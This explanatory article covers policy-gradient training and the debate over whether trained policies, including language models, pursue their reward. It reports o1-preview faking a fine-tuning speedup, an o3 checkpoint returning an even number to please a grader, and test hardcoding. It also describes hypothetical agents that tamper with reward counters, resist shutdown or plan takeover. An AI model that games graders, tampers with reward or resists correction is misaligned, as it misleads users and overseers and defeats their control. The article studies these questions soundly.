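# Does a trained policy pursue its training reward?

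## How policy-gradient training uses a reward

Engineers train a robot by assigning a number, called a reward, each time it drops a piece of trash into a bin. Does the trained robot pursue the reward, pursue getting trash into the bin, or just have trash-handling habits without any goal?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, something scores the result, and a training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Researchers have used it to produce programs that play video games, simulated robots that run and steer, and the language models behind chatbots. Watching the robot at work will not settle the question, because it would bin the trash in all three cases for as long as doing so brings reward. People disagree about which outcome to expect, but they agree about what the training procedure does with the score.

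Training adjusts the *policy*, a network that takes in what the agent observes (the state, s) and outputs a probability for each possible action a. These probabilities depend on the network's parameters, or weights, a long list of numbers written as θ. One run of the robot produces a *trajectory*, τ, which is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from start to finish. The *grader* is whatever assigns the rewards. For the robot, it might be a sensor in the lid of the bin. In other cases it is a program, a set of unit tests, a person, or a second network that imitates people's judgements.

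The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, often with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a discount factor of 0.99 per step. A reward of 1 then counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the quicker route has a slightly higher return. The robot may make hundreds of small movements before a can lands in the bin and it receives a single reward. *Credit assignment* is how an update distributes that reward over the earlier actions and the computations behind them.

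### The gradient

Policy-gradient methods change θ a little at a time, in whatever direction raises the expected return J(θ) fastest. Finding that direction might seem to require a model of the whole world, since the return depends on how the arm, the can and the floor behave. It doesn't, and the reason is short. J(θ) is a sum over possible trajectories, each contributing its return times its probability. That probability is a product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for what happens next. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to θ removes the environment's terms, because θ does not appear in them. Finally, the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the result is again an average over trajectories, which anyone can estimate by running the policy:

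∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here R(τ) is the return and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at step t. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-optimization chapter of its Spinning Up course, follows the same steps and notes that the reward function does not depend on θ either, so its gradient is also zero. The computation therefore uses the grader's output but no information about how the grader produced it.

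The simplest algorithm based on this formula is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992. It runs the policy once, adds up the rewards and then changes the weights:

θ ← θ + η · R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The last factor, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in which to move the weights to make action a more likely in state s, and it doesn't contain the reward. It equals the gradient of the action's probability divided by that probability, so a rare action gets a bigger push when it occurs, which makes up for its rarity. The return R(τ) sets the size and sign of the push. As Murphy puts it, a positive sum of rewards makes the trajectory more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The learning rate η is a small positive number that scales the whole step. The E in the first formula is an average over trajectories that the current policy produces, which REINFORCE estimates from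 a single trajectory.

The reward multiplies a change to the policy's weights. The policy need not receive the reward as an input, predict it, or represent it. The alignment researcher Alex Turner therefore argues that shaping a policy does not by itself make reward the policy's goal. The formula does not rule out such a goal either. Training adjusts the weights to increase expected return, but the mathematics does not determine what kind of network results.

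Plain REINFORCE assigns credit crudely. It multiplies the term for every action in an episode by the same R(τ), so if the robot spins round twice in the kitchen before it bins a can, the spinning gets credit along with the binning. Over many episodes this mostly averages out, since spinning is about as common in runs that fail. A common refinement credits each action only with the rewards that came after it. OpenAI points out that the earlier rewards add noise but contribute nothing on average, so a good estimate needs fewer trajectories without them.

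### A two-armed bandit by hand

A bandit is a problem with no changing state, in which the agent pulls one of several arms, as on a slot machine, and gets a reward. Suppose there are two arms, where left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0. The policy has a single parameter θ, with p(left) = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and training starts from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 1. If p is the current p(left), the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p for a left pull and −p for a right pull. Two left pulls in a row then update the policy as follows.

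| Pull | Reward | Change in θ | θ afterwards | p(left) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | – | 0 | 0.50 |
| left | 1 | 1 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| left | 1 | 1 × (1 − 0.62) = 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

A right pull would have changed nothing, because the step is multiplied by the reward, which is 0. The second step is smaller than the first because the policy already favours left. Further left pulls would keep moving p(left) toward 1.

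If we now freeze θ at 0.88 and swap the rewards, so that right gives a reward of 1 and left gives 0, the policy will keep pulling left 71% of the time indefinitely. The policy is just one number that sets how often it pulls left, so it has no input that the swap could affect and nothing in it represents reward. It would be strange to describe this policy as wanting reward, but not much follows for larger systems. A single number can't represent a goal of any kind, whereas a network that receives its past rewards as an input can learn to switch arms while its weights stay fixed.

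If training resumes after the swap, left pulls now earn 0 and leave θ unchanged. The policy pulls right 29% of the time, and the first right pull lowers θ by 0.71, to 0.17, which reduces p(left) to 0.54. If the earlier training had continued until p(left) reached 0.99, the first right pull would have taken a hundred tries on average.

That delay comes from a general feature of these methods called *on-policy* sampling, in which each update uses only actions the policy has recently taken. If a third arm paid 1,000 but the policy had a one-in-a-billion chance of pulling it, the arm would contribute to the expected reward. In any realistic training run, though, the policy would never pull it, so its payoff would change no weights. Ordinary supervised learning uses a fixed dataset that the network's mistakes do not alter, whereas here the policy's early behaviour helps determine which actions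 later updates can reinforce.

### Baselines and the critic

Suppose the grader adds 10 to every reward in the original bandit, so that left gives 11 and right gives 10. The expected change in θ at θ = 0 stays the same. Under the old rewards, it is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 for left plus nothing for right, or 0.25. Under the new rewards, it is 0.5 × 11 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 = 2.75 − 2.50, which is also 0.25.

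The result holds for any constant b and any number of actions. Weaver and Tao (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, credit it to Williams and give the proof in a couple of lines. The constant contributes b times the average of ∇ log π, and that average is the sum of the gradients of all the action probabilities. Since the probabilities always add up to 1, their sum never changes, and its gradient is zero. (The constant has to go on the return. Adding 10 at every time step is a different matter if the agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts, because longer episodes then earn more.)

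The constant does change how noisy the updates are. With rewards of 11 and 10, a single left pull at θ = 0 moves θ up by 5.5 and a single right pull moves it down by 5, so one right pull takes p(left) from 0.50 to below 0.01. The average update is still correct, but estimating it would take a great many pulls. Since subtracting a constant also leaves the average update unchanged, engineers reduce the noise by subtracting a *baseline* from the return. The most common baseline is the average return that the current policy gets from a state, known as the value of that state. The return minus this value is an estimate of the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's usual performance. Whether a reward of 10 makes an action more likely therefore depends on what the policy usually earns. If it usually earns 12, a reward of 10 makes the action less likely.

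Nobody knows the value of a state exactly, so many systems use a second network, the *critic*, to estimate it. In the usual method, which OpenAI describes, engineers update the critic alongside the policy but train it to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the returns that follow. If any part of the system represents expected reward by construction, the critic does. But in the methods described here, the critic only helps compute updates. The policy can act without it, and engineers usually discard it when training ends.

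Murphy notes that the policy and critic are commonly built as one network with two outputs. Errors in predicting return then also shape the layers that the policy uses, and whatever those layers have learned about return remains after the critic's output is removed. Training therefore acts on the policy only through its action probabilities when the networks are separate, but not when they share layers. Sharing layers does not by itself make the policy use what they have learned about return to get reward.

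### PPO and GRPO

Most current work uses descendants of REINFORCE. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which takes several update steps from each batch of sampled behaviour instead of one. After the first step, the batch no longer comes from the current policy, so PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. It then clips that ratio, which removes any further gain from moving it more than, say, 20% away from 1 in the direction the advantage favours. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version with no clipping or other restraint averaged −0.39.

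Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* as a variant of PPO that saves considerable memory by removing the critic. In language-model training, the critic is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others have about −0.58 each. These advantages would be the same if the reward for a correct answer were 100. If all four answers are correct, or none is, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) explains that such a question supplies no gradient from reward, and in its experiments it accumulates samples with nonzero advantages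 until there are enough for an update.

PPO and GRPO differ from REINFORCE in how large and noisy their updates are and in the computing resources they need. All three use the reward to weight the log-probabilities of actions that a recent version of the policy took.

### Language models start from text

The robot and the bandit begin with no relevant knowledge, so the first rewards act on more or less random behaviour. A language model begins reinforcement learning with a great deal of knowledge, because engineers first *pretrain* it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of text. Pretraining gives it no particular tendency to answer questions, however. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a pretrained Llama model continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W.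 Bush, then goes on to an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3, a model with further training, gives the answer in two sentences and stops.

That further training usually begins with imitation of good example answers. Reinforcement learning follows, with two main kinds of grader. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers and use its output as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a final mathematics answer with the known one or by running code against tests. The terms of the robot example roughly carry over. The prompt is the state, and in the basic setup a whole answer counts as one action and earns one reward, so every token in a successful answer gets credit, including false starts.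 When the model can call tools, its trajectory also includes text it did not write. *CriticSearch* (2025) excludes search results from the update and trains only on the model's own reasoning, queries and answers. Many recipes also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model's probabilities (the KL penalty), which ties the policy to what it learned before it was trained on any reward.

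The amount of reinforcement learning varies a lot between models. Lambert reports about 10,000 prompts for the verifiable-reward stage of Tülu 3, while DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until its benchmark scores stopped improving, then fine-tuned on about 800,000 filtered samples and ran reinforcement learning again. Some developers now train separate specialists with reinforcement learning and use them as teachers for a single final model, so some of the final model's habits come from rewards given to other networks. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

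Pretraining matters to the question about the robot in two ways. First, human text is full of exams, bosses, bonuses, software tests and people who cheat on them, and it now includes plenty of writing about reinforcement learning. A language model can therefore have some representation of a grader, and of what graders tend to reward, before it receives any reward, unlike a network that starts from random weights. Second, pretraining determines which behaviour appears in the first samples. Because the updates act only on what the policy does, training can immediately reinforce a strategy that the pretrained model occasionally tries, but may never reach one that the model never tries, however high its reward would have been.

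## What counts as pursuing the reward

"Pursuing the reward" can mean at least six things, and the trash robot can illustrate all of them. Suppose a sensor in the lid of the bin counts each object that falls past it, and a computer adds 1 to the robot's reward for every count.

- The robot earns high reward. The count is high at the end of the day, whatever goes on inside the network.
- It pursues a proxy goal, meaning a goal that coincided with reward in training. If every bin in training was green, the robot may aim at getting objects into green containers, and a green laundry basket will do.
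- It games the specification, which means that it scores well by a solution the engineers did not intend. It might fish the same can out of the bin and drop it in again.
- It represents the grader and acts on that. The network encodes something like a belief that the lid sensor does the counting, and the robot would behave differently if it came to believe that a ceiling camera did.
- It values reward for its own sake, so it would aim at a high count even if nothing else it aimed at depended on the count.
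- It tampers with the reward by changing the mechanism that computes or records it, for instance by editing the file that holds the count.

Successful training produces high reward by design, but none of the other claims follows from that, and most of them don't follow from each other. The robot can fish the can out of the bin out of habit, with no belief about sensors. A robot that values reward above everything else may bin trash honestly for years because the counter is behind a locked door. A robot can also tamper with the counter without valuing reward. If it aims to get trash into bins and knows that rewards change its weights, it has a reason to seize the counter so that nobody can train that aim out of it. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner contributed to Turner's argument, classifies that case as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

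### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

Much of the confusion comes from the term "reward hacking". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed "avoiding reward hacking" among five research problems about accidents in machine learning, and grouped it with the problems that come from having the wrong objective function. According to Turner, the paper's definition covered two different behaviours. One is trying to increase the numerical reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function to always return the largest number the computer can store, or by searching for the input that a particular reward model scores highest. The other is finding an unintended way to produce high-scoring output, such as hardcoding the correct answer to each unit test instead of writing the function. Turner thinks that almost everything people have since called reward hacking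 in language models is the second kind, and is therefore weak evidence about whether the models aim at reward.

Later definitions tend to leave out motive. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition, under which reward hacking occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy for the true reward function leads to poor performance on the true reward function. Even the single-parameter bandit policy could meet this definition if the arm that gave reward was not the arm its owners wanted it to pull.

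It can also be unclear which score a policy is gaming. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates misspecified-reward exploitation, in which training reinforces behaviour that scores well but that the developers did not want, from task gaming, in which a model cheats on a task given in its prompt. Misspecified-reward exploitation cannot be diagnosed from the model alone, because it also depends on the reward function that trained the model and the one the developers would have preferred. Task gaming can be visible in a single transcript. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked models to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what the script did. After several failed attempts, OpenAI's o1-preview rewrote the script to copy the reference model and add random noise to the weights to "simulate" fine-tuning.

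Exploiting the training reward and cheating on a task often occur together but don't have to. A language model that learns to flatter because its reward model scores flattery highly has exploited its training reward, though it had no task to cheat on. Conversely, training on documents about reward hacking can make a model cheat on tests, so a model that cheats did not necessarily learn to do so from a faulty training reward. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar complaint in *steve2152's Shortform*. He defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in reinforcement learning through strategies that whoever set up the reward did not want, and wonders why everyone applies the term to the lying and cheating of OpenAI's o3.

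"Specification gaming" is a better name for scoring well by an unintended solution, and "reward tampering" for changing the mechanism that computes or records the reward. The distinction still depends on what counts as part of that mechanism. Suppose a model is asked to speed up a function and overwrites the timer so that it reports zero seconds. This is reward tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, but specification gaming if the timer is an input to the reward function, as a camera would be.

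### Two definitions compared

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets lots of reward and reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. In his example the task is eating pizza, so a reward optimizer would rather receive the reward without the pizza than eat the pizza without the reward. The definition concerns only the agent's choices, and Turner states that an agent can satisfy it without explicitly representing reward or internally searching for it.

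*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, instead defines the term by what happens inside the model. A model is *reward-seeking* to the extent that it has some internal representation of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what earns a good score. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in an evaluation or a monitor in deployment. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is slightly broader than the usual one, since earlier writers often restricted the term to the training signal.

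Their definition is also relative to a range of inputs. A model might rely on habits about what satisfies users in ordinary chat, but reason about graders when it gets a long programming task that resembles its training environments. Whether such a model is a reward-seeker depends on the inputs being considered.

An agent can satisfy either definition without satisfying the other. Consider a coding model that aims to give users working programs and doesn't care about style. It believes its grader prefers list comprehensions to for-loops, which are two ways of building a list in Python, so it writes comprehensions. It would switch to loops if it came to believe the grader had changed. This model is a reward-seeker to some degree on coding tasks. But it is not a reward optimizer, because it would deliver a working program that earns no marks rather than a broken one that earns full marks.

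In the reverse case, the trash robot goes through a series of rooms that each contain a bin and a pedal. Only one of the two adds to the robot's count in each room, and a green lamp lights up above that one. Training could leave the robot with two simple rules: fetch trash if the lamp is over the bin, and press the pedal if the lamp is over the pedal. When the lamp is over the pedal, the robot could bin trash for no reward or press the pedal for a reward, and it always presses the pedal. It therefore meets Turner's definition, although nothing in it represents a counter.

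One might object that this robot isn't a real reward optimizer, because it would follow the lamps even if the engineers made them misleading, whereas a real one would still find the reward. Whether the objection holds depends on what "reliably" means. The robot reliably prefers reward to the task only in rooms with accurate lamps, and Turner's definition doesn't specify how wide a range of situations the preference must cover. A forecast he later built on the definition is stricter, requiring the preference across diverse tasks and an attempt to influence the reward signal itself.

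Højmark and colleagues exclude a well-known real case that resembles the lamp robot. An agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to loop endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. It got a high score in a way its designers did not intend, but it had no awareness of a grader. Højmark and colleagues add that the boundary isn't sharp, because such awareness comes in degrees and models may represent "grader" or "reward" differently.

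### Reward as an end and as a means

A *terminal* reward-seeker treats reward, or the grader's approval, as an end in itself. An *instrumental* reward-seeker pursues approval to protect some other objective, for example because low scores would lead its developers to modify it, or because high scores might bring it influence later. Højmark and colleagues count both as pursuing the reward, since under oversight both act on beliefs about what the grader rewards. But once oversight ends, an instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to keep satisfying a grader that can't affect anything it cares about. A terminal reward-seeker's behaviour is hard to predict at that point, because it is unclear what approval would mean without a grader.

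Turner originally argued that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". His definition of a reward optimizer is broader because it depends only on an agent's choices. A model could value something else entirely, yet choose reward over the task throughout training so that training does not change its goal. This model would fit the definition for as long as reward protects its goal, but it would not refute Turner's claim about intrinsic value.

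A model's written reasoning is not a reliable way to tell the two apart. Turner gives four possible explanations for a sentence such as "To get higher reward, I should do X": the model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a pattern from texts in which AIs talk about reward, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake. Reasoning about graders does not even establish that a model is trying to please them. *Metagaming* is researchers' term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, and Højmark and colleagues point out that a metagaming model may ignore the grader's preferences or act against them.

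Some disagreements about the evidence are partly disagreements about these definitions. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes a reward-seeker as a model that cares about reward terminally, and reports that nobody had observed one at the time of writing. Højmark and colleagues report that reward-seeking is already observable in frontier models. Both claims could be true of the same model, because Højmark and colleagues use a definition that includes instrumental cases and that a model can meet on one kind of input alone.

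### Which reward?

Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, who supervised the work by Højmark and colleagues, also wrote *Physics of RL*, a post about when training produces reward-seeking. In a reply to a comment, he says a model might think of reward as what the grader wants, what will update its weights, or the number in a particular memory location. In ordinary training these coincide, because the grader's verdict is stored as a number that determines the update. But they can differ, and an agent that aims at one may not pursue the others.

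GRPO scores each answer against the others in its group, so the update depends on more than the grader's verdict on that answer. In a group of four, a correct answer's advantage is 1.73 if it is the only correct one and about 0.58 if three are correct, although the grader gives it a 1 both times. A model that aims at the verdict has a reason only to answer correctly, but one that aims to have its present behaviour reinforced as strongly as possible would do better if its other attempts in the group failed. The second model is a *fitness-seeker*, an AI that aims at being reinforced or selected, or at some near cause of it. Reward-seekers are one kind of fitness-seeker.

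If an agent edits the stored reward number after the training program has read it, the number changes but the weight update and the grader's verdict do not. Once engineers freeze the weights and deploy the model, there are no updates and often no reward number. A monitor may still judge the model's outputs, so the definition used by Højmark and colleagues, which is about the grader's verdict, can apply there. Turner's choice between reward and task is harder to apply to a deployed model, because someone first has to say what would count as reward.

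### Planning and treating the grader as fixed

Meinke distinguishes taking actions that lead to high reward, as a traditional policy does, from thinking about the grading process and then optimizing for it. In the comments on *Physics of RL*, Byrnes replies that this conflates two separate distinctions. The first is whether an AI plans ahead. The second is whether it treats the grading process as a part of the environment that it can change like any other, or acts as if the process were fixed.

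In Byrnes's example, someone builds a powerful agent to improve their own health, and its reward is computed from their heart rate, sleep duration and number of steps. The two distinctions give four ways this can go wrong.

| | Grading is part of the environment | Grading is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | The agent carefully plans a takeover, sets its reward signal to infinity and builds a fortress around its processors. | The agent carefully plans to force its user into endless exercise and to stop anyone from switching it off. |
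| Does not plan ahead | The agent happens to interfere with its reward signal a little. Training reinforces this until the agent does it reliably. | The agent happens to game the health measures a little. Training reinforces this until it reliably threatens its user into exercising. |

In the lower left cell, an agent comes to control its own reward signal (often called *wireheading*) without planning to. Training has reinforced a series of accidents, and the agent may have no concept of reward. Conversely, an agent that plans well may leave the signal alone. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* contrasts two designs. An AI that optimizes for a higher future reward signal will see a benefit in tampering with the process that produces the signal. An AI that evaluates plans with its current model of what is valuable will reject tampering, because changing the signal achieves nothing valuable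 according to that model.

Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking fits neither column. A model can have detailed beliefs about a grader and supply what it rewards without trying to change it. Meinke says a reward-seeker could even produce the outcome the health agent's owner wanted, with useful exercise routines and encouragement. In his view, such a model might behave badly off distribution, or it might behave perfectly well because it works out what a good reward model would reward if there were one in that situation. Turner's later requirement that the system try to influence the reward signal fits the left-hand column much more closely.

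### Six cases

The table applies the definitions to six cases. Several entries are conditional because the description of the behaviour omits information needed to apply the definition.

| Case | Reward optimizer (Turner)? | Reward-seeker (Højmark and colleagues)? | Gaming or tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lookup table with a good action for every training situation | Only on choices that the table includes | No | Gaming, if some listed actions are unintended solutions |
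| An agent that always runs right, after training in which the rewarded coin was always at the right-hand end | No, because it runs right even when the reward is elsewhere | No | Neither |
| A habit of marking hard tests to be skipped | No, if the habit continues after it stops paying | No | Gaming |
| Hardcoded test answers | The act alone doesn't show it | Yes, if the model does it because it believes the tests determine its score | Gaming |
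| A model that returns 4 when asked for an odd number, because a visible grader rewards even ones | One choice of the right kind, which is too few to be reliable | Yes, on this input | Gaming |
| An agent that overwrites its stored score | Yes, if it reliably gives up the task to do so and the new score counts as reward | Yes, if it acts on a belief about how the score counts | Tampering |

Meinke gives a lookup table as the limiting case of a policy that takes highly rewarded actions without representing reward. If training included choices between getting reward and doing the task, the table will have stored the rewarded option, so it can still look like a reward optimizer on those choices.

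The agent that runs right has a different fault from the one that loops for points. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues distinguish reward hacking, in which a system exploits a badly specified objective, from misgeneralisation, in which it extends possibly correct feedback in an unintended way. The agent was correctly rewarded for reaching the coin, but it learned to run right. DeepMind (2020) uses "task specification" broadly, to include the choice of training environment. In that sense, the engineers made a specification error by always putting the coin in the same place, but the agent still has no representation of a grader.

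*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, uses the test-skipping habit as an example of reward hacking without reward-seeking. The model in this example always adds a skip marker to difficult tests without ever reasoning about the reward process. The paper also allows for the opposite, where a reward-seeker works out what its grader rewards and earns it honestly. Hardcoding could come from a similar habit or from a belief that passing the tests determines the score. A model with that belief would redirect its effort if it learned that the tests no longer counted, while a model with only the habit would carry on hardcoding.

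The odd-number case is a real transcript. Højmark and colleagues gave the task to a late checkpoint, a copy saved near the end of an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The prompt asked for a random odd number but also contained an apparently stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewarded even outputs. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and returned 4. They hand-picked the transcript, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. Putting the conflict in the prompt also complicates the interpretation, because models sometimes recognise such a conflict as a test and give the answer they think the evaluator wants.

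We don't know why the agent overwrote its score. It may value a high score. Training may have reinforced accidental overwrites until they became a habit. Or the agent may be protecting some other goal from further training, like the robot that seizes its counter.

### When the grader and the task agree

If the robot's counter is accurate and nobody can tamper with it, a robot that aims for a high count, one that aims to bin trash and one that acts only from habit can all have the same probability of taking each action in every training situation. They then have the same expected return, as they would under any grader that scores only their actions. Training may still produce one kind of network more easily than the others, depending on how networks learn.

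More varied training can expose some of the differences. If the engineers put the coin in a new place in each level, the agent that always runs right starts to miss it and loses reward. Varied training may fail against a reward-seeker, because it does the task whenever the grader scores the new situations correctly and it predicts the grader correctly. When the grader makes a mistake that the reward-seeker can anticipate, the reward-seeker scores higher than a model that does what the developers intended, so training pushes toward reward-seeking.

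A reward-seeker and a model that follows its developers' intentions can produce the same outputs throughout training, yet still differ in what they would do if they held other beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may make reward-seeking hard to train away. They measure it by changing a model's beliefs about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

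## The argument that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal

Turner's July 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents whose main goal is reward. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it changes how the agent makes decisions. The agent's eventual goal, if it has one, depends on those changes.

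In a December 2025 follow-up, Turner separated three claims that the essay had conflated. The first is that the definition of reward does not make it a trained agent's goal. The second is that reward functions do not encode goals in realistic settings. The third is that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily try to optimize reward. Only the third is a prediction, and most of the essay's argument supports it.

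### Whom the argument answers

Turner was answering people who he thought assumed that a trained agent tries to maximize reward. He quotes the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, which defines the subject as learning "how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". He also quotes a survey that describes the agent's job as finding a policy that maximizes some long-run measure of reinforcement.

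Both sentences describe the problem that a learning algorithm has to solve, and a policy made entirely of good habits could solve it. One commenter defended the survey on roughly these grounds, arguing that finding a high-reward policy is the agent's job in the sense that researchers would replace an algorithm that failed to find one. But Turner doesn't think loose wording is the whole explanation. He writes that he did a PhD on reinforcement learning theory and still believed that trained policies were trying to get reward.

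In 2025, Turner also named Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 post "List of Lethalities" as an example of predicting doom from reward optimization as if it followed from the definition of reinforcement learning. That description is hard to reconcile with the post, where Yudkowsky writes that training hard on an exact loss function does not create an internal representation of that function that the AI keeps pursuing in new environments. He does warn that an AI that perfectly maximized the rewards its human operators assign would kill them, but that is a claim about what would happen if someone built such an AI.

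Turner's other example, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, fits better. According to Turner's comments under the essay, Bengio claimed in a workshop talk that trained policies would by default maximize reward even outside the situations they were trained in. A commenter wondered whether Bengio had only meant that the training procedure searches for a high-reward policy. Turner thought not, because Bengio's next slide cited a paper arguing that advanced agents will intervene in how their reward is provided. Turner adds that Bengio later seemed to back down, in a way that didn't fit the slides.

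Before Turner, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) distinguished a system's purpose, the job that training fits it for, from its goal, whatever the system itself works to optimize. A bread knife, for example, has a purpose but no goal. In *Utility ≠ Reward*, Vladimir Mikulik, who developed these ideas with the same group, applied the distinction to reinforcement learning and concluded that a policy does not in general optimize for its reward. Turner goes further and denies that a reward function encodes a goal at all. He also expects that trained agents won't strongly optimize any reward signal, including the one that trained them.

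In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, posted in December 2022, Sam Ringer describes reinforcement learning as more like selective breeding than like giving a dog a biscuit when it sits. In his analogy, someone asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds the ones that do and kills the rest. Eventually there are dogs that sit on command, though no dog ever got a biscuit. Ringer concludes that training may or may not induce a strong drive toward goals, and that he had been wrong to assume it would.

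Several readers pointed out that the breeding analogy can mislead. A breeder chooses among finished dogs, while a policy-gradient method adjusts one network a little at a time. Training may therefore never reach a network that would score very well, if every path to it runs through networks that score badly. Ringer agreed in the comments that whether a network would score well and whether training would find it are separate questions. He thinks a model with a goal close to reward would clearly score highly, but considers it an open question whether gradient descent is likely to find one.

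### The argument in five premises

Turner's main example is going out for pizza with friends after work. When you take a bite, the taste releases reward in your brain. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite: that it will be fun to see your friends, that the pizza shop is nearby, that you have ordered and should take out your wallet, and that you should raise the slice to your mouth. None of these thoughts is about reward, so the evening makes you more likely to go out for pizza but doesn't make you value reward. If you had been thinking about how the pizza would activate your reward circuitry, the same process would have strengthened that thought. After enough evenings like that, you might start choosing things because they produce reward.

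Turner's other example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts trash in a bin. He calls reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the word's pleasant associations. Suppose the robot works out that the button triggers updates and considers pressing it. The robot can predict that pressing the button would make it more likely to press it again. But its training has strengthened decisions about trash, and those decisions give it no reason to seek that update.

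Turner does not number his premises, but there are five:

1. When an action earns reward, the update strengthens the computations that led to the action.
2. During training, those computations are mostly about the task.
3. Updates act only on behaviour that the policy has tried, so an agent that never presses the reward button never learns a habit of pressing it.
4. Early in training, the policy has no thoughts about reward for the updates to strengthen.
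5. The values that form first give a capable agent a reason to avoid becoming a reward optimizer.

Turner concludes that reward will not be the agent's main goal, though he expects generally intelligent agents to value it somewhat. He concedes that changes to a network's weights may not translate neatly into English "thoughts", and claims only that his account is more plausible than the assumption it replaces. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which do not use a model of the environment to plan.

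### What an update strengthens

In the original essay, Turner wrote that reward reinforces computations the network already performs. He corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true in general. The update moves every weight, including those that had no influence on the choice, in whatever direction makes the rewarded action more likely.

We can see this in a policy with three weights. The robot grabs at something with probability sigmoid(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃), where x₁ is 1 if a can is within reach, x₂ is 1 if another part of the network predicts reward, and x₃ is 1 if the wall is blue. The weights start at 1, 0 and 0, so only the can affects the decision. When all three inputs are 1, the robot grabs with probability 0.73. If it grabs and earns a reward of 1, a learning rate of 1 raises every weight by 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. The prediction of reward now influences grabbing, although it had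 no effect on the decision that earned the reward.

The blue wall now influences grabbing just as much. But over more episodes, the robot will see blue walls when there is nothing to grab. If those useless grabs earn less reward than usual, training will push w₃ back down. Training rarely makes such a correction to the weight on an accurate prediction of reward or the weight on seeing a can within reach, so it could leave this policy relying on the can, the predicted reward, or both.

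Turner accepts that, in the pizza example, an idle thought that pizza is rewarding could get connected to the decision to buy it, but he calls this only one direction in which values could develop. He thinks updates build most easily on abstractions the network already uses. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and then gets a fright from a bear can readily learn to run from large furry animals in general. For the technical version, he refers to the neural tangent kernel, which describes how an update on one input changes a network's outputs on others.

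With this correction, the first premise is a matter of degree. Updates favour computations already at work but can also bring others into use. Their effect therefore depends largely on what the network represents at the time, which makes the claim about early training more important than it looks.

### Task or reward

Turner himself raised a difficulty for the premise that the computations behind rewarded actions are mostly about the task. If training includes both mazes and sonnets, each task strengthens its own skill, but both would strengthen any computation that aims at reward. Turner replies that such training also favours agents that simply do the rewarded activities, and that wanting reward is only one motive that would lead an agent to do them. Other motives could also apply across tasks. For example, a language model might learn to do whatever the user asked, and nearly every prompt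 would strengthen that too.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that this argument overlooks how much reward policies with different motives earn. A system that understands the world well will tend to earn more by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He therefore expects gradient descent to favour policies that seek reward over time. He argues that limited exploration would not prevent this unless reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition.

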